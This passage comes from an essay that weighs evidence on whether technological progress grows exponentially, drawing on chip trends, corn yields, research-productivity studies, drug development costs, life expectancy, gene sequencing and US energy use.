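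Kurzweil's version, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, has not held up since 2001. If the doubling time had continued to shrink, it would now be well under a year, but for AI chips it has been between 1.7 and 2.5 years. AI chips differ from the general-purpose computers in Kurzweil's data, but they have attracted more money and talent than any other kind of chip, so acceleration should be easiest to find there.

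Computing has grown exponentially, at varying rates, for well over half a century, which is longer than a sceptic in 1975 would have had reason to expect. A forecaster who trusted the trend that year would have done very well, but one who trusted the trend in clock speeds in 2000 would have been badly wrong within a decade. Growth stayed exponential because the industry paid for more and more engineers, and they kept finding new ways to improve chips when the old ones ran out.

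## Corn yields and the rising cost of new ideas

Chips improved exponentially while the industry's research grew 18-fold, so we can't infer from them what a constant research effort would have achieved. US corn provides better evidence because agricultural research stayed about constant from 1980 to 2008. *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, an OECD essay by Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives rounded figures for that period. Corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 to 150. That annual gain was 1.5% of the yield at the start but only 1% at the end, so the growth rate fell by a third.

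Whether corn research became less productive between 1980 and 2008 depends on how the gains are measured. The same effort added as many bushels in 2008 as in 1980, but that was a smaller percentage gain. Economists usually choose percentages because, in standard growth models, income per person can grow exponentially if technology does. That makes percentage growth worth measuring, but it isn't a reason to expect a constant research effort to sustain it.

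A forecaster needs to know which curve yields follow. Clancy's example stops in 2008, so later harvests provide a small test. The table extends a straight line and an exponential, both drawn through 100 bushels in 1980 and 150 in 2008.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 179 | 189 | 179.3 |
| 2025 | 180 | 192 | 186.5 |
| 2026 | 182 | 195 | 180.7 (forecast) |

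The first two yields are US Department of Agriculture figures from Farm Policy News' *USDA Says 2025 Corn Production Hit 17 Billion Bushels* (2026). The last is the department's forecast, from Farm Policy News' *USDA Reports Largest-Ever Combined Corn & Soy Planted Acreage*. The straight line almost exactly matches the yields for 2024 and 2026, while the yield from 2025's record crop is about halfway between the two curves. The line rises by 1.8 bushels a year rather than 1.5 because Clancy's figures are rounded. Three years are too few to be conclusive, because one good summer can move yields by several bushels, but they favour additive growth. Iowa Farm Bureau's *USDA Releases Delayed November WASDE after Skipping October Report* puts the trend since 1996 at 1.88 bushels a year, which is now about 1% of the yield.

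### How much research went into corn

The example works only if research stayed constant. US public spending on agricultural research as a whole stayed roughly constant. According to TerraDaily, it grew by only 0.5% a year from 1970 to 2000 and then stagnated.

Bloom and colleagues got a very different result when they counted only public and private research on corn. Research on breeding and genetically modifying corn rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. When they added research on protecting the crop from pests and weeds, the increase was 5.3-fold. The blogger Scott Alexander, describing their charts of crop research, gives a range of 6- to 24-fold.

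The longer period probably explains some, but not most, of the difference from Clancy's constant effort. Even the 5.3-fold increase works out to 4.2% a year, and at that rate corn research would have more than tripled between 1980 and 2008. More likely, corn research grew quickly within a total that hardly grew. Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) also compares productivity growth in all of US farming with all US farm research. On that measure, growth per researcher falls by about 2.5% a year, compared with 5% to 9% for corn.

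The corn figures are rough. According to the appendix, Bloom and colleagues had only eight years of data between 1960 and 2001 on how private breeding research was divided among crops, so they interpolated the other years. They had no direct data on how companies divided crop-protection research, so they averaged three indirect measures.

Still, if even the lower figure is about right, corn research became less productive by either measure. Yields rose by about as many bushels a year at the end of the period as at the start, but with at least five times as many researchers. Cotton is an exception, where research, including crop protection, rose only 1.7-fold and growth per researcher increased.

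Research also takes a long time to affect yields. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) criticize Bloom and colleagues for comparing each year's research with growth at about the same time. In the two models that economists use most often for farm research, the effects of research build up slowly and last for 35 or 50 years. Corn yields in 1980 therefore depended partly on research from the 1940s. This delay can matter a lot. Annual spending on wheat breeding rose by perhaps a third or a half between the early 1970s and the late 2010s, but Alston and Pardey estimate that the stock of useful knowledge grew about fivefold, because spending before 1970 had been so much lower.

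So the steady gains in Clancy's example may partly be a delayed result of earlier growth in research. Breeders must also keep replacing varieties that stop working as pests adapt and climates change. In Alston and Pardey's model, this maintenance eventually takes up all of a constant research budget, and productivity stops growing. That is a lower baseline than even additive growth, though corn yields show no clear sign of it yet.

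### The economy-wide result and Alexander's reply

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as

growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers,

where the effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Clancy illustrates the second part with an industry that spends $20 million in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000. Its effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years, even though some of the money goes on equipment.

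Under this definition, research productivity falls whenever the same number of researchers adds the same amount each year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Alston and Pardey say they would object much less to that title.

For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by TFP growth and research by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of this fall comes from the increase in research, because TFP growth fell by less than half. Alston and Pardey found a 38-fold fall in research productivity in a similar calculation with their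 own data.

Measuring growth in absolute terms rather than percentages would make the fall in research productivity smaller but would not reverse it. Even if total factor productivity tripled over the period, its absolute gain each year would have less than doubled, while the amount of research grew 23-fold.

In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), Alexander argues that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the null hypothesis, the result to expect unless there is evidence against it. US economic growth was about 2% a year in 1930, and the number of researchers has since grown about 25-fold. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, it would now be 50% a year. At that rate, someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned around $50 million in 2018.

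At a conference on the paper, Alexander heard Michael Webb, one of its co-authors, defend the original comparison. A new material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets engineers fit 5% more on a chip, however many were there before, so Webb thought it made sense to compare percentage improvements with the number of researchers. This is a good reason to measure discoveries in percentages, but it doesn't show that a researcher will keep making them at the same rate.

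Alexander's example is effective against the assumption that research productivity stays constant. Bloom and colleagues report that most growth models of the previous decade relied on that assumption. But the example is weaker support for his own null hypothesis, because growth could have risen from 2% to 4% as research expanded, which would be neither constant nor absurd. Better evidence for his view comes from the many separate fields in which inputs grew much faster than results.

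Alexander's null hypothesis is also compatible with both the additive and exponential baselines. By "constant progress" he means a constant percentage improvement for chips and a constant number of discoveries for chemical elements. Either way, he thinks a field needs more and more researchers to keep up the pace because the easiest discoveries come first. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, concludes that progress will slow unless the number of people looking for ideas grows fast enough or AI does some of the looking. Alexander is more willing to trust the trend. He admits he can't explain why straight lines on graphs last so long, but points out that people who declared such trends impossible have a bad record.

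### New technologies and patents

Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that Bloom and colleagues measure the wrong thing. In Clancy's summary of their 2021 critique, progress comes mostly from new categories of technology rather than improvements to old ones. People invented cars instead of breeding faster horses, and the telephone made many journeys unnecessary. Each technology may therefore get harder to improve without progress as a whole becoming harder.

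Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection, which is one reason they calculated the economy-wide figure. If new categories of invention made up for exhausted ones, research productivity would hold steady across the economy, but it has fallen. They also measured research productivity at individual companies using sales, employment and market value, all of which can grow through any kind of invention. It fell at more than 85% of the companies in their sample.

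Guzey and Rischel would not accept the economy-wide figure, because they reject TFP as a measure of innovation. They have a point, since Clancy cites work by the economist Dietrich Vollrath that attributes part of the slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less often. But only a very large error could hide a 23-fold increase in results. The objection also applies less well to corn, because yields already reflect any new kind of technology that gets more corn out of an acre, including genetic modification.

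In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately measured how many ideas firms get from their research, using patents to count ideas, and how much firms grow when they have more patents. Their data combine US patents with census records for private firms outside agriculture from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. So did the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. A firm that doubled its research spending typically got about 20% more patents in the early years and nearly 40% more by the 2010s. Earlier studies had found falling patent productivity partly because they looked only at publicly traded companies, which account for a shrinking share of US patents.

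The link between a firm's patents and its growth didn't weaken either. The growth that patents don't account for did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Changes in regulation or competition could also have slowed growth.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, partly because many firms keep inventions secret. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and be getting harder to find. The steady link between patents and growth makes it less likely that firms are simply patenting more trivial inventions.

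Alston and Pardey found much the same thing in wheat. The number of US wheat breeders has stayed near 200 since 1970, while the number of new varieties rose from 20 or 30 a year in the 1990s to about 70 by the mid-2010s. Yet yields kept rising in a straight line. Breeders became more productive at making varieties, but some of the new ones only replaced varieties that pests or disease had overcome.

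These findings matter a great deal to anyone trying to reverse the slowdown, because they suggest looking for solutions outside the laboratory as well. They matter less for deciding whether exponential growth is the baseline, because 1% growth in technology takes more research than it used to, whether ideas are scarcer or each one does less for the economy.

### Jones's equation

Chad Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed an equation in 1995 that covers most of these possibilities. If *A* is the level of technology and *S* is the number of researchers, then

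yearly gain in *A* = *δ* × *S* × *A*^*φ*,

where *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If it is positive, researchers add more each year as technology advances, because they can build on what others have found. If it is negative, they add less, because the easy discoveries have gone. (The *φ* in the earlier reinvestment model measured how fast returns fell, and equals 1 minus this one.)

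When *φ* = 1, the gain is proportional to *A*, so a constant staff produces exponential growth. When *φ* = 0, *A* drops out of the right-hand side, and a constant staff adds the same amount every year. Suppose technology starts at 100 and gains 2 in the first year. After a century it reaches:

| | Constant staff | Staff grows by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| *φ* = 0 | 300 (additive) | 739 (exponential) |
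| *φ* = 1 | 739 (exponential) | about 59,500 (super-exponential) |

The two cells with 739 come from paths that are identical in every year. So we can't tell from a long exponential trend, such as the ones Crawford lists, whether technology feeds its own growth or people kept hiring more researchers. We need data on research to distinguish them. If hiring stops, growth stays at 2% a year in the first case, but in the second, technology improves by only the same fixed amount each year.

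For any *φ* below 1, steady exponential growth requires a growing staff. Dividing the equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *δ* × *S* × *A*^(*φ*−1). This stays constant only if *S* grows 1 − *φ* times as fast as *A*, so

growth rate of technology = growth rate of researchers ÷ (1 − *φ*).

If the research staff grows by 2% a year, technology eventually grows by 4% a year when *φ* = 0.5, 2% when *φ* = 0 and 0.8% when *φ* = −1.5.

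The last value is close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, a *φ* of about −1.5 using the alternative wage measures in their appendix. For corn, *φ* is between −2.7 and −5.4. At −2.7, a 10% rise in yields cuts the number of bushels each researcher adds by 23%. For chips, *φ* is 0.8, because each doubling took only slightly more research than the last.

These estimates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which research counts as corn research and how long it takes to affect yields. Clancy's example, in which constant research produces constant gains, would put *φ* for corn at 0. Fort and colleagues add that an equation can always match the data if economists can choose a new exponent for every industry and period. But an exponential baseline for a constant number of researchers would require *φ* to be 1, and neither version of the corn data gives a value close to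 that.

### Whether reinvesting a constant share is enough

In Crawford's model, an economy grows exponentially because people reinvest a constant share of what they produce. Research spending grows along with the economy, but scientists' wages normally grow too, so the amount of research grows more slowly than the spending.

A country that produces $10 billion a year and spends 3% of it on research has a research budget of $300 million, enough to employ 3,000 scientists at $100,000 each. If output and wages both double while the population stays fixed, the same 3% comes to $600 million, but each scientist costs $200,000, so the country can still afford only 3,000.

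Bloom and colleagues show this in general. If *s* is the share of output *Y* that goes to research, and *L* is the population, the number of scientists is *sY* divided by the wage. The wage is proportional to output per person, *Y*/*L*, so *Y* cancels and the number of scientists is proportional to *s* × *L*. So a constant share of output pays for a constant number of scientists unless the population grows. With a constant number of scientists, Jones's equation gives exponential growth if *φ* = 1, additive growth if *φ* = 0, and slower than additive growth if *φ* is negative.

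Crawford could reply that research also needs equipment, and a richer country can give each scientist more of it. Bloom and colleagues consider a model in which the yearly gain in technology is proportional to research spending, measured in goods rather than people. In this model, reinvesting a constant share of output is enough to sustain exponential growth, even with a fixed population. However, the model also predicts that growth per effective researcher will stay constant, and they found that it fell 41-fold. They counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by wages so that an economy of this kind would pass their test.

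Americans haven't spent a constant share of output on research either. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold, while the US population has grown only about 2.5-fold, by Alexander's figure. If skilled wages roughly kept pace with output per person, the share of output spent on research must have risen about ninefold. This increase helped sustain growth, but it can't continue indefinitely because the share can't exceed 100%.

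*Ideas getting harder to find*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that harder ideas don't by themselves imply stagnation. That is correct as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. But reinvesting a constant share won't make it grow fast enough in a country whose population has stopped growing, and evidence from corn and the US economy suggests that the country's percentage growth would then slow.

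## Drugs, lifespans and gene sequencing

Corn research expanded several-fold while yields kept rising by about the same number of bushels a year. Drug research has a worse record. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, according to Jack Scannell's OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. In 2012, Scannell and colleagues had found that the number halved about every nine years, which amounts to a factor of about 100 over sixty years. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

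The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010 and has approved roughly twice as many a year since, but the cost of each one grew by about 8% a year. A constant number of new drugs each year is additive growth in the stock of medicines, and each dollar of research bought a smaller and smaller share of a new drug. So Eroom's law holds whether we measure progress in percentages or absolute amounts.

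Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline when they counted effective researchers instead of dollars. The number of new drugs per researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, while Eroom's law implies a 17-fold fall per dollar. One likely reason for the difference is that they divided spending by skilled wages, which tend to rise faster than prices. Approvals later recovered enough that the fall from 1970 to 2014 was fivefold.

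A simple count of drug approvals gives a COVID vaccine that protects billions of people the same weight as a minor improvement for a few thousand. Scannell accepts this problem, and adds that an approval today isn't equivalent to one in the 1960s. Drugs earned more as they became more expensive to develop, so investors did well until about 2000. But the industry's net income, which was about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, is now smaller than its research spending.

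### Why new drugs became so expensive

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he told Lubroth that they still broadly explain the years from 1950 to 2010.

They called the first "better than the Beatles", because a new drug must compete with excellent old ones. Once a patent expires, generic versions often end up selling for about a tenth of the branded price. Generics made up a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. Companies therefore have little reason to look for another antidepressant or blood-pressure drug, and they move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed. On this account, past success makes the next success worth less even if ideas are no harder to find, much like the falling return in the reinvestment model.

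The second cause is cautious regulation. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, and later scandals led to more requirements, which officials rarely relaxed. Scannell now thinks it is unfair to blame regulators, because they mostly reflect what the public wants. Doctors in the 1950s treated patients as experimental material, which may have been very productive, but few people would want to go back to that.

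Companies also got used to solving problems by adding staff and projects, because research was so profitable for decades. This raised costs without a matching rise in approvals.

The last cause is too much faith in molecular biology and automated screening. In the early 1970s, chemists working on drugs for stomach acid tested compounds in live animals. Each round was slow, but it showed a compound's effect on acid, its side effects and how the body handled it. From the 1980s, companies instead screened huge numbers of compounds for how tightly they bound to a single protein, and often discovered the other problems too late to fix them. The share of drugs that succeed in human trials stayed flat for fifty years.

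Scannell has since refined this last explanation. He argues that the most important factor is "predictive validity", or how closely a laboratory test's ranking of drug candidates matches the ranking that trials in patients would give. Raising the correlation between the two by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds.

An invented example makes this less surprising. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidates would work in patients, and a laboratory test passes 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 8 good candidates and 198 bad ones pass, and a company has to try about 26 in people for each drug it finds. If the company tests 100,000 candidates instead, it finds more drugs but still needs about 26 attempts for each. With a better test that still passes 80% of the good candidates but only 5% of the bad ones, the company needs about seven.

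Good tests also tend to become redundant once they have led to effective drugs. Researchers used accurate animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure to find drugs that worked, and those drugs are now the generics that discourage further research. The diseases that still lack effective drugs are largely those without a good model. This is a persuasive explanation for the sixty-year decline, though nobody has established how much each cause contributed.

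### The trend since 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding around the time it was named. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell says approvals per dollar have been roughly flat since 2010. If they had kept halving every nine years, they would have fallen by another two-thirds by 2025. A forecast made in 2010 by extending the six-decade exponential trend would have been far too pessimistic.

Part of the improvement came from genetics, which helped researchers match drugs to patients with rare inherited diseases. But each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so a count of approvals exaggerates the recovery. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) is a review covering the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials. It found that efficiency stabilized between 2012 and 2023 without a sustained turnaround, because too many drugs still failed in late trials.

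More recent figures are mixed. Seventy-nine new drugs reached patients somewhere in the world in 2025, according to the data company IQVIA's *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026). But development took as long as at any time in the past decade. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development roughly quadrupled between 2001 and 2025, then fell by 3.9% by the start of 2026. Some of that fall comes from a change in how the data were collected.

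Returns on drug research have recovered more clearly. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates the return that the largest drug companies can expect on their research, based partly on forecast sales. It fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then rose to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. Scannell's essay gives a reason to discount some of the earlier fall, because companies attract attention after unusual success and then tend to drift back to the average. But the recovery depends so heavily on one class of drugs that it isn't much evidence that discovery in general has become easier.

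### Life expectancy

In 2002, the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that the highest life expectancy for women in any country had risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Bloom and colleagues cite this result to argue that life expectancy normally grows by constant amounts. In the United States, life expectancy rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and 1.8 per decade after 1950.

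But the same progress looks exponential if we measure death rates. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years. If medicine halves the risk at every adult age, someone aged 68 faces the risk that someone aged 60 used to, and adults gain about eight years of life. Halving the risk again adds another eight. So a steady percentage fall in death rates produces a steady gain in life expectancy. A gain of 2.4 years per decade requires death rates to fall by about 2% a year.

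Most of the gain in life expectancy from saving children can happen only once. Cutting infant mortality from 22% to 1% adds about 13 years to life expectancy if the survivors live to 60 on average. Saving the remaining 1% would add less than a year, even if they all lived to 80.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) estimated how long people born in each year would live on average in 23 rich countries. In the country with the longest average lifespan, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Many people born between 1939 and 2000 are still alive, so the paper used six methods to forecast their remaining deaths. The forecast gain was between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, 37% to 52% less than before. On the old trend, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100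 on average, but none of the forecasts reaches 100 even for those born in 2000.

When Andrade and colleagues tested five of the forecasting methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans were already known, some underestimated the gains. In the longest-lived countries, the average error ranged from 13% to 79% of the shortfall that the same method now predicts for people born over the following twenty years. Bias could therefore explain a little or much of the predicted slowdown, depending on the method. In Switzerland, which often had the longest lives, 54% of the slowdown came from ages under five, and that part has already been observed. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as expected, the average Swiss gain would be 0.32 years, down from 0.52.

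There is a more hopeful result in Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. They divided 13 Western European countries into 450 regions and measured life expectancy from 1992 to 2019. The table gives the average gain in days per year:

| Regions | Women, 1992–1999 | Women, 2010–2019 | Men, 1992–1999 | Men, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
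| Longest-lived tenth | 60 | 44 | 90 | 77 |
| All regions | 72 | 40 | 101 | 65 |
| Shortest-lived tenth | 94 | 39 | 129 | 59 |

Bonnet and colleagues conclude that gains in life expectancy in the leading regions were remarkably stable, so people elsewhere could still live much longer. That conclusion fits the data for men better than the data for women. Oeppen and Vaupel's trend equals a gain of 88 days a year, but women in the leading regions gained only half of that in the 2010s, and women in the longest-lived region gained 48 days a year. These regions are European and Japan has usually held the world record, but the slower pace among Europe's leaders suggests that the record trend has weakened.

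In 2024, the demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. They called "radical life extension" implausible this century. They estimated that only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places will reach 100. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20% cut in death rates from all causes.

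*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, from the longevity non-profit Lifespan.io, collected replies to Olshansky's study. The biologist Steven Austad praised it as an account of the recent past, but still expects treatments that target ageing itself. In 2000 Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born, and both agreed that this would require a breakthrough. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to reverse ageing, objected that the study shows what will happen without a breakthrough but gives no reason to think one implausible. De Grey's logic is right, but a default forecast shouldn't include a breakthrough just because nobody can rule it out. Olshansky's group also said that its limits were not "brick walls".

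The steady gains in life expectancy have stopped in the United States. Bloom and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they saw no slowdown since 1950. At 1.8 years per decade, Americans should have gained about 2.5 years between 2010 and 2024, but they gained 0.3, according to figures in *The US life expectancy rebound* (Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues, 2026). Life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, but Mehta and colleagues attribute this mostly to recovery from the pandemic. They attribute the stagnation of the 2010s to drug overdoses and a slower decline in heart disease death rates. Overdose deaths are a poor measure of medical technology, so life expectancy can stall while medicine improves.

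### Years of life saved per trial

To measure medical progress more directly, Bloom and colleagues looked at individual diseases. They estimated the years of life saved by multiplying the share of deaths a disease causes by the years of life lost per death and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. They then divided the years saved by the number of clinical trials published on the disease, which was their measure of research effort.

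In 1985, each published cancer trial went with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. For breast cancer it fell from around 16 years to less than one. Research productivity for cancer had risen until the mid-1980s, so the fall since then is steeper than the fall over the whole period:

| Disease | Period | Fall in years saved per trial | Fall in years saved per publication |
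|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 4.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 22.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 25.3-fold | 5.3-fold |

The last column counts all scientific papers on the disease instead of trials, and it shows almost no decline for cancer as a whole. Trials are probably a poor measure of effort, because researchers may have started running more of them for the same amount of work, and papers have the same weakness. All six cases show a decline, but the cancer figures depend too much on the choice of measure to support a precise rate.

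### Gene sequencing

Few technologies have improved as fast as DNA sequencing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked what it cost to sequence a human-sized genome at the centres it funds:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halved about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
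| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 2.7 years |

The sudden drop came when the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Manufacturers have since advertised even lower prices. Illumina announced a $200 genome in 2022 and Ultima Genomics an $80 one in 2025, but these prices exclude much of the labour and equipment costs that the institute counted.

Costs fell exponentially throughout, but the rate changed so much that neither earlier trend was a useful forecast. Extending the 2001–2007 trend gives a cost of over $1 million per genome in early 2012, about 150 times the actual cost. Extending the 2007–2012 trend gives a cost of less than a tenth of a cent by 2022.

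Sequencing became about 180,000 times cheaper in two decades, while new drugs per dollar first fell and then stayed flat, because sequencing was never what made drugs expensive. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a successful drug between 2000 and 2018 cost $173 million on average. Including failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and including the cost of tying up investors' money for years raises it to $879 million. This is far below Deloitte's $2.67 billion for 2025, so the breakdown is more useful than the total. Failure and delay make up four-fifths of the cost, and cheaper sequencing reduces these costs only if it helps researchers choose drugs that work or test them faster.

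Gene sequencing has helped produce treatments for some rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. In common diseases, single genes usually matter much less. Many psychiatric drugs also act on several proteins at once (Scannell calls them "magic shotguns"), so finding one gene may not lead to a treatment. Around 90% of drug projects still fail in people after promising results in animals and cells.

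Progress in a tool is therefore weak evidence of progress in the result, unless the tool improves the step that limits that result. Someone who knew in 2001 how cheap sequencing would become might well have predicted many cheap new drugs. Sequencing may still have helped, because drug discovery might have declined even further without it. Its benefits could also arrive slowly. Scannell borrows a comparison with American factories, which at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. Large gains came 20 or 30 years later, after owners had rebuilt factories around smaller motors at each workstation.

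### Drugs designed with AI

AI could make a larger difference than sequencing if it helps researchers predict which drugs will work in patients. Insilico Medicine announced that on 9 September 2026 it had treated the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 (large-scale) trial of a drug from generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, is meant to treat lung scarring. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

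Evidence from earlier trials is encouraging but limited. Roland compares drugs that small companies developed with AI against drugs from similar companies that didn't use it. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI group succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, a substantially higher rate than in the other group. In Phase II, where researchers first look closely at whether a drug works, the two groups did about equally well. Too few of the AI drugs have finished Phase III to compare.

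The sample is small, and IQVIA sells data and services to drug companies. Roland argues that if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, which hasn't happened. This is a fair point, and it implies more of these drugs are getting through both phases. But success rates across the industry haven't improved.

These results are roughly what we would expect from Scannell's argument. Most of the companies used AI to design a molecule for a target biologists already knew about. Better chemistry can make a drug safer and easier for the body to absorb, but it can't help much if the target has little to do with the disease. Scannell expects AI to be most valuable where companies combine it with good human data, and warns that with poor biological models it only produces wrong answers faster. The Phase I success rate is already 75%. Even raising it to 100%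 would produce at most a third more drugs from the same number of candidates, so larger gains would have to come from Phases II and III.

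## Energy use, aircraft speed and nuclear power

Medicine kept changing, even where progress became slower or more expensive. By contrast, energy use per person, airliner speed and American nuclear output all rose for decades and then stopped rising. Supporters of the stagnation thesis often cite all three. Crawford also uses energy as an example of long-lasting exponential growth.

### The Henry Adams curve

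In the book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the futurist J. Storrs Hall named this curve after the historian Henry Adams, who had noticed that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a growth rate of about 7% a year. Some of that growth came from better engines. Adams estimated that engines in 1900 got three to four times more power out of each ton of coal than those in 1840, so the amount of coal burned must have grown by only about 5% a year.

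Hall extends the 7% trend back 300 years to the first steam engines and divides it into 3% population growth, 2% greater efficiency and 2% more energy used per person. Energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s, and Hall blames this for much of the slowdown in technology since. Science fiction writers had assumed that energy use would keep growing when they predicted flying cars and most of their other inventions. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this argument on Overcoming Bias and agrees with it.

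US data fit only part of Hall's account. By that account, population growth and rising energy use per person should together have raised total energy use by 5% a year. The US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) shows that it rose from 33.5 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) in 1950 to 66.0 quadrillion in 1970, or 3.4% a year. Energy use per person came closer to Hall's account, rising from 227 to 331 million Btu over the same period, or 1.9% a year, according to the *Monthly Energy Review* (2018).

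Over longer periods, though, 2% is too high. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022), a critique of Hall's chart, counts firewood as well as fossil fuels and puts energy use at about 4 kilowatts per person throughout the 1800s. Nearly all the growth came between 1897 and 1973, when energy use rose by an average of 1.4% a year and only tripled.

Hall's chart looks more impressive because its vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts and its smooth curve adds a constant 2.5 kilowatts to an exponential that grows 2% a year. The resulting curve isn't exponential, because its growth rate rises. At 4 kilowatts, only 1.5 kilowatts are growing, so the total grows by 0.75% a year, and at 12 kilowatts it grows by about 1.6%. Hall argues that firewood shouldn't count. This makes sense for measuring mechanical power, since wood mostly heated rooms. But coal heated rooms too, so counting coal but not wood makes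 a switch from wood to coal look like growth.

Crawford's essay on The Roots of Progress says the curve rose for "a couple of centuries" before it flattened. With wood included, the rise lasted less than eighty years, and the plateau has now lasted more than fifty. The curve shows that energy use can grow quickly for a lifetime and that this growth can end within a few years, while the physical limits are still centuries away. Crawford's point that those limits are distant therefore does little to help predict when a particular trend will stop.

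### Why Americans stopped using more energy

Energy use per person equals economic output per person multiplied by the energy used per dollar of output. The growth rates of the two therefore add up to the growth rate of energy use per person. These are the annual rates from the EIA's figures, with continuous compounding:

| | 1950–1970 | 1970–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | +2.4% | +1.8% |
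| Energy per dollar of output | −0.5% | −2.0% |
| Energy per person | +1.9% | −0.2% |

Crawford argues on The Roots of Progress that greater efficiency can't fully explain the plateau, because efficiency was improving before 1970 too. It doesn't explain everything, but energy use per dollar fell four times as fast after 1970 as before, which accounts for about 70% of the change in the trend. Slower economic growth accounts for the rest.

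Not all of the fall in energy use per dollar came from better machines. Industry's energy use per person fell by 36% between 1973 and 2019 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2020), partly because Americans bought more services and imported more of their goods.

The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 gave people a reason to save energy. US spending on energy rose from 7.7% of GDP in 1970 to 13.1% in 1980. By 1998 it had fallen to 5.8%, yet energy use per person was only 4% higher than in 1970. So high prices may have started the slowdown in energy use, but they can't explain why it lasted.

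*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of old energy forecasts, provides similar evidence. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast US energy use in 2000. They got the prices of oil and electricity about right but overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Their model left out much of what people would learn about using less energy.

Output per person more than doubled between 1970 and 2017 while energy use per person fell by 9%. Economic growth therefore doesn't require ever more energy per person, though cheaper and more plentiful energy might have made growth faster, as Hall believes. Energy use is a poor measure of progress because energy is an input, and an improvement such as a better refrigerator reduces the amount people use. A sudden break in the trend is still worth investigating.

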